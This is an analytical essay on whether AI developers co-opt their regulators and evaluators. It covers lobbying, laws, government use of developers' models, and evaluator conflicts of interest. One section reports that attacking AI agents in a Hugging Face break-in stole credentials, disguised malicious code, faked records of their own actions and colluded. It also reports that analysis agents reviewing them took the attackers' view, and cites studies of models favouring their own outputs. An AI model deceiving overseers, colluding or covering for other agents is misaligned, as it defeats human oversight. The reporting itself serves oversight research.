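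AB 1405, a more modest law, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Newsom signed it in September 2026 with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the 2025 draft, auditors would enrol with a state agency and pay a fee, and anyone could report their misconduct to the agency. A registry makes it easier to find auditors and to notice repeated complaints about one. But enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one.

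Under both designs, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Yew and Judge point to credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate those bonds highly. A developer that can choose among ten recognised auditors needs only one of them to be lenient. The protection therefore depends less on the quality of the average auditor than on how quickly the state removes bad ones.

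The state must also decide who is qualified to audit. If it adopted qualifications written by the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, the companies would influence who could become an auditor as well as choose which one to hire. This may partly explain why two of them supported a registry. A simpler reason is that both had promised under the White House accord to hire an external auditor, and a registered auditor's approval may look more credible.

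Congress could still override California's work, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would have done so in part.

### Europe's code of practice

In the European Union, companies influenced both the AI Act and the guidance on complying with it. Google asked legislators to clarify that an early draft didn't cover open-source software. Yew and Judge note that the final Act exempts open-source systems, except in certain categories, such as high-risk uses. This exemption is narrower than the one Google requested, and many independent programmers also wanted one, so it's hard to say how much Google's lobbying mattered.

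A more personal connection helped the French developer Mistral. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticised the technology industry. After he began working with Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements.

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and described developers' duties only in broad terms. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that formal technical standards would have taken too long, so legislators provided for a code of practice instead. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia and civil society.

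The Act gives developers of general-purpose models a leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one. As the process neared its end, critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the text. For this, Gardhouse and colleagues cite an article that one of them, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote, so their account does not independently confirm the complaint.

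Critics also objected to the weakening of human rights protections. According to an article cited by Birhane and colleagues, each draft weakened them further until they became optional. The final code concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other serious risks, but they have more freedom to decide which of those matter.

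A requirement for outside evaluation survived, with two exceptions. Developers must let independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but a developer could also use it after a half-hearted search.

The code also turned company practice into a way to comply with the law. It requires developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework, much like those Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced voluntarily. A developer can point to the code to show that it meets its obligations under the Act. By 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

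Developers still choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and then justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code lists safeguards for AI agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, without requiring any of them. The European AI Office can challenge a developer's choice, and the European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But if all the leading developers choose similar safeguards, officials may come to accept those as the state of the art, as Edelman found judges did with employers' procedures.

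Companies also have a large role in writing the formal standards for high-risk AI systems. The European committee that drafts them consists largely of industry members, because civil society groups often lack the money or awareness to take part. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the committee fell behind schedule. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work, but committees that need agreement on technical details are often slow anyway.

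### Election money

Companies and their executives can also try to influence who writes future laws. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in promised funding. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money directly to candidates. The group favours light national rules over separate state laws. Meta set up its own political groups instead, though Birhane and colleagues describe Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of Leading the Future.

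In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Soon afterwards, in a Democratic primary in New York, a group linked to Public First Action supported Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future campaigned against him.

Brockman gave his own money, so the contest wasn't strictly between OpenAI and Anthropic. It still shows that AI companies don't always want the same laws. But disagreement between companies doesn't guarantee that the public is well represented. Both sides may ignore a question that matters to voters but not to AI developers, such as who should pay for a data centre's electricity.

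The effect of the money is hard to measure. A candidate who wins with a super PAC's support might have won without it. The spending may also affect politicians whom no group has attacked, because they can see what happened to a colleague. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to an expert in Wei and colleagues' study. A legislator who weakened a bill for that reason would not appear in any record of campaign spending.

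### The case for involving companies

Companies argue that rules written without their expertise may be impossible to follow or may fail to make anyone safer. The AI Act provides some support for this. It requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this may not work for an AI agent, which might already have taken an irreversible action. Legislators wrote much of the Act before agents were widely used, and engineers who build them could have pointed out the problem.

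Anthropic's trouble with the unclear thresholds in its first safety policy also supports Amodei's warning against being too prescriptive. If California had written similar thresholds into law in 2023, courts might have had to enforce them even after Anthropic stopped trusting its own.

However, this is a reason to listen to companies, but not to let them decide. Industry experts often mix useful facts with what their employer wants. The former congressional staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave legislators helpful information along with claims that suited the company. Policymakers who know little about a subject can't easily separate the two.

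Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and civil society groups develop more technical expertise of their own. California's academic advisers and the independent chairs of the EU code partly provided this expertise, because they could judge a company's objections and didn't work for the company. But they depended on developers for information, and often had to rely on a company's own figures when it claimed that a safeguard would be too expensive or wouldn't work.

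## What changes when the regulated firm sells the technology itself?

Officials who rely on a developer's figures may also use that developer's model to interpret them, and the model could affect their conclusions. This is unusual among regulated industries. A bank takes risks with borrowed money and a nuclear power station with its fuel, but inspectors don't need either firm's products to assess it. Even if a nuclear inspector's office runs on electricity from the plant, the electricity doesn't affect the inspector's findings.

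An AI developer sells the hazardous technology it makes to the governments and evaluators that oversee the company. How much control the developer keeps after a sale depends on how it delivers the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change it, block certain requests or end the service. If the model runs inside a government's secure systems, the developer may be unable to reach it, but the government still depends on the developer for new versions. A customer that downloads an open-weight model can keep using that version whatever the developer does later.

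### Regulators as customers

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Within days Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google followed with Gemini at 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok at 42 cents for 18 months.

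Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency with 2,000 employees would normally pay $30 a month for each of them, or $720,000 a year. A $1 offer would save it nearly the whole amount. When the offer ends, the agency has to find the money or retrain staff who have built their routines around the product. Companies in many industries use cheap introductory offers, and taxpayers benefit while they last, especially if several suppliers then compete for the renewal. These offers matter for oversight because institutions with power over the companies could accept them. Anthropic's was open to Congress, which decides whether to pass laws that would bind the company, and to the courts, which would interpret those laws. Nobody has shown that a cheap subscription changed a vote or a ruling.

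Larger deals can be harder for the public to examine. Biddle (2026) described the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, using records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels, reviews plans for clinical trials and helps choose which sites to inspect. Elsa originally ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of Anthropic's models, according to Law360. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, quoted a reviewer who said work that had taken two to three days now took six minutes. Officials who spoke anonymously to Regulatory Focus (2025) had mixed impressions, and one complained that Elsa had no information published after April 2024. Elsa also invented studies, according to *US Food and Drug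 Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

The agency later switched Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini. Athni doesn't say when or why. The switch suggests that a regulator can replace a supplier, but Google has more business before the FDA than Anthropic does. The FDA has cleared heart-rhythm software for Google's Fitbit devices, and it will have to judge Google's future health products too.

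The FDA says that Elsa's models don't train on data from the companies it regulates. This should stop a drug maker's secrets from reaching a developer through training, but it wouldn't show whether a model was more lenient towards its own maker's products. Nobody has reported that Gemini favors Google's products in this way, but outsiders would struggle to find out, since even simple facts about Elsa are unclear. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported that the FDA built Elsa in Amazon's cloud for government data, while Athni describes a Google cloud.

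Elsa has also become harder to do without. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, came with a platform that combines more than 40 FDA systems, which staff can search through Elsa. Athni warns that one error could now spread through a whole review, and that reviewers who rarely work with the original evidence may lose the skill to notice it. In April 2025 the FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees, although it soon began rehiring some. After another such cut, the agency might have too few people to check Elsa's work. It could still change suppliers, but might find it very difficult to work without one.

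The British government has negotiated as a customer and an overseer in the same documents. It signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers the use of AI in public services, possible investment in British infrastructure, and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The department that signed it also runs the institute, so an unwelcome test result could complicate talks about investment, and officials who wanted the investment might prefer a milder result. The combination could also help the testers, because a company that hopes for public contracts has a reason to cooperate.

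### Investigators who use the developer's models

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a well-documented case of overseers using a model made by the company they were overseeing. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the others had run on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't use.

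OpenAI had to adjust GPT-5.6 Sol before it was useful to the investigators. The model's safety filters for hacking interfered with their analysis, so OpenAI supplied a version without them. It also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Both changes helped a great deal, but the investigators needed OpenAI's consent for them.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators took some time to notice several of their errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which attacking agents had faked the record of their own actions found 96 but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that started the message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote on X that the outputs were often "missing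 key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

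The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might have made the model more likely to do the same. They checked samples by hand but still had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng tested whether models judge their own work fairly. They had models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than those of other models and people, even when human judges considered them equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference became stronger.

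A model's preference for its own answers isn't always a bias, because those answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks with answers they could check, such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. But when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did when they were wrong.

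A model from another company may not be a fully independent judge either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. All three studies used models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of their tasks were much shorter than an investigation of a hacking attack, so they are only indirect evidence about what went wrong at OpenAI.

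Similar mistakes reduce the value of a second check. Suppose a company's records contain 50 bad cases and a checker misses 20% of them, which leaves 10. A second checker also misses 20%, but the number of cases left at the end depends on whether it misses the same ones:

| Second checker | Bad cases left |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 2 |
| Shares half of the first checker's blind spots | 6 |
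| Shares every blind spot | 10 |

An independent second checker misses 20% of the 10 cases the first checker missed, or 2 cases. If it shares half of the first checker's blind spots, it misses 5 of the 10 for the same reason the first did, plus 20% of the other 5, for a total of 6.

The second checker has the same error rate in every row, so testing it alone wouldn't show which row applied. Somebody would have to give both checkers the same cases and compare what they missed. Human experts can share blind spots too, particularly if they trained together or received the same files. But two copies of one model probably have far more in common than two people do, and a hundred more copies might find few of the cases the first two missed.

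### Evaluators with other business in AI

The evaluator may also earn money from the technology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test the models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

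Accenture already had a commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt the model, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier, with plans for hundreds of thousands of its IT workers to learn ChatGPT Enterprise.

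If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, its report could reduce demand for the services those 30,000 people are learning to provide. Accenture would survive a quarrel with Anthropic, since it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and can sell services based on OpenAI's models instead. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator is on its one large client. But its deals with both developers give it a reason not to alarm customers about AI in general.

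This is hard to reconcile with the criteria that Anthropic published in October, which say evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could argue that Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic. The criteria would then exclude a small nonprofit that accepted a modest fee, but allow a large company with a much bigger commercial interest in the result.

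Since 2002, a stricter US law has barred financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the company in 2000 for other services than for the audit. A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between its Claude business and its work as Anthropic's evaluator. The rule would also have a drawback, because a consultancy that installs Claude at many companies can see failures in ordinary use that a specialist in laboratory tests may not see.

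Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, knows what an attack by AI agents looks like from the victim's side. It also has less reason than Accenture to protect Claude's reputation, because its platform hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude.

The Next Web reported that Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia could lose chip sales if a safety problem slowed AI developers down. It also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Hugging Face became an evaluator under Nvidia's ownership, its parent company would own Anthropic shares even if Hugging Face owned none. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity would achieve little unless it also covered their owners.

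### When a developer withdraws its model

A supplier can also cut off a customer that depends on its model. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, offers its users models from several developers. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November, about 11 weeks later.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice. Two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

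These were disputes between competitors, and no developer is known to have cut off a regulator or an evaluator because of criticism. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations is a sign that developers may treat evaluators differently. But the disputes show that a customer's access can end within days or weeks when it depends only on the developer's goodwill.

An overseer that uses a model as an office tool is in a similar position to Cursor. The overseer can switch to another developer's model if it has the time and money to rebuild its software and retrain its staff. An agency preparing a case against its supplier would have to plan for losing the tool halfway through, even if the supplier had never threatened to withdraw it. An evaluator can have a worse problem because it also studies the model. If OpenAI withdrew a model that METR was testing, METR could use Claude for some of its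 office work but not as a replacement for the model under test.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer can also put pressure on its supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026 while negotiating a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a private supplier should not decide how the Pentagon operated, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

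On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically used for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The two positions were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

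The Pentagon's dependence on Claude slowed its move to other suppliers but did not stop it. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the military was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which had announced an agreement to supply its classified systems within hours of the February order. By 11 September, more than six months after the order, the Pentagon was close to finishing the change, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

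Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had acted without giving the company a chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed in national security systems. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

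In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Two of the three judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

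The judges also relied on two earlier incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that one possible military operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think Anthropic had acted with hostile intent, but held that the second law did not require it as long as the Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might fail during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

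Part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since all developers train their models and can update them. Anthropic differed mainly in insisting on limits the Pentagon didn't want. Other suppliers could conclude that a safety restriction is a commercial risk, especially if they need government contracts more than Anthropic does.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, military contractors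 that use Claude may be breaking their contracts.

Selling to a government therefore doesn't always make the government lenient. But the Pentagon acted as a customer in this dispute, not as a safety overseer. It used that power to try to remove two of Anthropic's own safeguards, and then to punish the company for defending them. The courts only partly protected Anthropic, because the military could still replace Claude with a competitor's model.

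### How this differs from aircraft certification

Governments relied on companies to check their own products long before AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. The employees act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them. The system exists largely because the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers who know each design as well as the manufacturer's staff.

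The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. A 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose for this work.

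An embedded evaluator at an AI company faces some of the same pressures as the Boeing employees did. In one respect, the Boeing employees were worse off than METR's researchers at Anthropic, because the company that employed them also made the aircraft.

AI creates a new problem for oversight because the product can help inspect itself. FAA engineers could analyse test data from the 737 MAX using tools that did not share the aircraft's faults. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviews its own transcripts, the same flaw might cause both the misconduct and the failure to notice it.

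An AI model can also be changed more easily after evaluation than an aircraft can after certification. An airline has physical control of the aircraft it buys, and significant design changes need the regulator's approval. A developer can update a model on its own servers overnight, so an evaluator's report may describe a version that customers no longer use.

The FAA also had more legal authority over aircraft than any American AI agency has over models. After the second crash, it kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months, although regulators in several other countries had grounded the plane first. The Trump administration had no public procedure to follow when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

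### What overseers gain from using the models

An overseer that refused to use any developer's model would avoid some of these problems but might not be able to do its job. Wijk and colleagues wrote that without AI their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. Realistically, the alternative to flawed AI analysis was to read a small sample, which might have missed how the agents organised the attack.

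Regular use can also teach officials a model's weaknesses. FDA reviewers discovered for themselves that Elsa could invent research, and they might have taken a supplier's warning about this less seriously.

However, experience in one part of an organisation may not reach the people who make its decisions. The military had been using Claude in a war when the Pentagon defended its view of the risks in court, but Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment was "based on a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works".

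## How can co-optation be told from useful cooperation?

An overseer can depend on a developer for access, money or even the models it works with, and still do its job well. A rule can also benefit a company and the public at once. For example, a law requiring developers to report break-ins by their agents might reassure customers and let victims protect themselves sooner. So a company's support for a rule isn't reliable evidence that the rule is weak or hurts the company's competitors, though people who suspect co-optation often look first at who benefited and draw that conclusion. Nor is a company's opposition reliable evidence that a rule is effective, because companies also oppose badly written rules.

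### What would prove capture?

Research on regulatory capture offers a stricter test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, expect anyone who claims that an industry has captured its regulation to show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
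3. Deliberate action by the industry to cause the shift, effective enough to explain a good part of it.

Intent is often the hardest part to prove. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one interested observer expected, not what the commission went on to do. A leaked memo in which an AI executive hoped to tame an evaluator would likewise not show that the evaluator had been tamed.

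They also criticise the common argument that large companies stop opposing a rule because it keeps out competitors. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and he presumed that they wanted to keep out newcomers, who would have to pay for the same equipment. But a rule can also survive because the public supports it or because American laws are hard to change. Similarly, a leading AI developer might support a law requiring safety frameworks because it has already written one, because it wants to burden competitors, or because it thinks the law is good.

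Carpenter and Moss believe people diagnose capture far too readily, and often recommend abolishing a rule they could have repaired as a result. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 to the public, but lobbying reduces its value to 60. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, since the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying reduced the value to minus 10, it would be strong capture, and the public would do better to repeal the rule or start again.

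One writer quoted in Democracy Journal called Carpenter and Moss's way of defining capture "exceptionally demanding", and the two accept that they may miss some real cases. When lobbying happens in private, the evidence of intent may never become public.

The public interest is also hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps little with advanced AI, because Congress has passed few relevant laws. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act offer more guidance, but companies influenced both. Using either as the measure of the public interest assumes that this influence did no harm.

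### Five questions about an arrangement

METR and the other evaluators make no rules, but the same demand for evidence helps in judging whether a developer has co-opted them. An evaluator can lose its independence without anyone planning it, so intent matters less here, mainly for deciding whether the developer deserves blame.

One test is whether the overseer could publish an unwelcome finding. This should be clear from the contract, if the parties disclose it. It also matters whether the overseer has published one, because a right that nobody has used is weak evidence. For example, METR reported in March 2026, before Anthropic gave it desks and laptops, that a member of its staff had discovered several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents.

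One test is whether the oversight changed a decision, though changes to decisions are harder to find than changes to documents. METR criticised a section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. A more accurate report is a real improvement, but Anthropic could make every correction without changing which model it releases or when.

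One way to tell co-optation from useful cooperation is to ask who can end the arrangement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, but this gave it no right to access the model. Anthropic may have had a good reason for declining, but the institute could not require it to give one.

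One way to tell co-optation from useful cooperation is to compare the arrangement with what would have happened without it. METR's work at Anthropic looks useful compared with having no outsiders inside the company, but much less impressive compared with a law that gave public inspectors the same access permanently. The comparison with a law is fair only if the voluntary arrangement made that law less likely, which nobody has shown.

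| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could the overseer publish an unwelcome finding?** | Unknown; the accord does not require publication | Yes, with redactions in narrow categories | Partly; Transluce can't report on internal models, and METR's terms are vague |
| **Has it done so?** | No known case | Yes, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | No reports yet |
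| **Did a decision change?** | OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its pilot; no known effect on a model | No known effect on training or release | Unknown |
| **Who can end it?** | Any signatory can ignore it without a set penalty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **What would have happened without it?** | Unknown; Senate talks had already stalled | METR would probably have continued its reviews from outside | Unknown; the evaluators would probably have had less access |

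METR's work at Anthropic looks most like useful cooperation, because METR can publish criticism and has done so. It is too early to judge OpenAI's pilot, since ITPro says the evaluators' reports are still to come. If they contain serious criticism and OpenAI renews the agreements anyway, that will be good evidence of independence. A favourable report would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the evaluators were co-opted or that OpenAI's systems are safe in the areas they examined.

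The questions are hard to apply to the accord until its signatories have hired their auditors. Carpenter and Moss's standard suits it better. If Zuckerberg and Huang did help to stop the White House's plan for a public-private regulator, as reported, then two companies acted deliberately and plausibly affected policy. To establish capture, someone would still have to show that the regulator would have served the public better than the accord, which would require the text of the draft order. Saying that "the industry" captured the policy would be misleading, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had wanted the government involved.

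### Do companies want weaker rules or rules that exclude competitors?

Critics of AI developers make two nearly opposite accusations. Birhane and colleagues, who looked for signs of industry influence in news coverage, worry that companies weaken or escape the rules meant to restrain them. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is a federal agency overriding stricter state laws, as two American banking regulators did with state mortgage laws before the 2008 financial crisis.

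FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson fears what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out newcomers. In September 2026, he said developers that wanted both new regulation and permission to coordinate were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley incumbents, though he competes with them and so has a commercial reason to object. Advocates of open-weight models share the worry.

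Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how capture could happen with technology laws in general. A few large companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while its cost is spread across a public that has little reason to organise against it. Regulators also lack technical knowledge and have to guess where a new technology is going. Dickinson therefore wants courts to rely mainly on general laws against fraud and harm, which apply to every company and which no AI developer helped to write.

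The two accusations predict different behaviour when legislators argue over particular provisions:

| Provision | Companies that want weaker rules | Companies that want to exclude competitors | What leading developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory outside audits** | Oppose them | Support them | Promised audits voluntarily; OpenAI and Anthropic backed a registry of auditors |
| **Penalties before any harm** | Oppose them | Accept them, if small firms would struggle more | Anthropic asked California to drop them; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the whole bill |
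| **Lighter duties for small developers** | Have little reason to object | Oppose them | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which puts its main duties on large developers |
| **Federal rules in place of state laws** | Support them if they are weaker | Support them if newcomers would find them expensive | Anthropic drafted a bill to replace significant parts of state law |

The record on these provisions better fits the accusation that developers weaken rules than the accusation that they use rules to exclude competitors. A developer trying to exclude competitors had little to gain from SB 53's focus on large companies. But the evidence covers only a few laws, and it doesn't rule out exclusion later, for example if Congress made the accord's four layers compulsory for everyone.

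Both accusations could be true of the same law. A federal statute might save the leading developers money by being weaker than the state laws it replaced, and still require paperwork that a ten-person company couldn't afford. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes both tactics as ways for dominant firms to secure their position. It also argues that debates about safety and regulation can be decoys that draw attention away from who finances and controls the industry, even when critics start those debates in good faith.

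The idea of a decoy is a useful reminder that METR could do excellent work without changing the industry's concentration of wealth. But it doesn't help much in telling co-optation from cooperation, because on this view critics who examine a company's safety claims may be helping the industry whether or not their work makes a model safer.

Carpenter and Moss suggest a reason to expect companies to weaken regulation more often than they use it to exclude competitors. Companies can easily agree to ask for less regulation because it saves all of them money, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. The AI industry's divisions in September are consistent with this, since the largest companies could not agree on binding rules and smaller ones such as Cohere suspected a trick.

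Developers respond to the accusation that they want to exclude competitors by pointing to how little they have asked for, such as the narrow antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver, and several experts agreed that existing law already allows some of this cooperation. The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic makes a joint plan to exclude competitors less likely, but both companies could benefit from the same expensive rule without one.

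In August, Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. He did not think that competition among model developers had already disappeared, so his accusation the next month was a prediction about what new rules would do. Fierce competition also gives incumbents a reason to want barriers to entry.

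The diagnosis matters because the remedies conflict. If safety rules mainly exclude newcomers, the answer may be fewer rules or generous exemptions. But if companies have mainly weakened the rules, removing the rest would give them more of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss make this point about corrosive capture generally and recommend replacing a badly weakened system with one that works.

### Overseers that the companies did not choose

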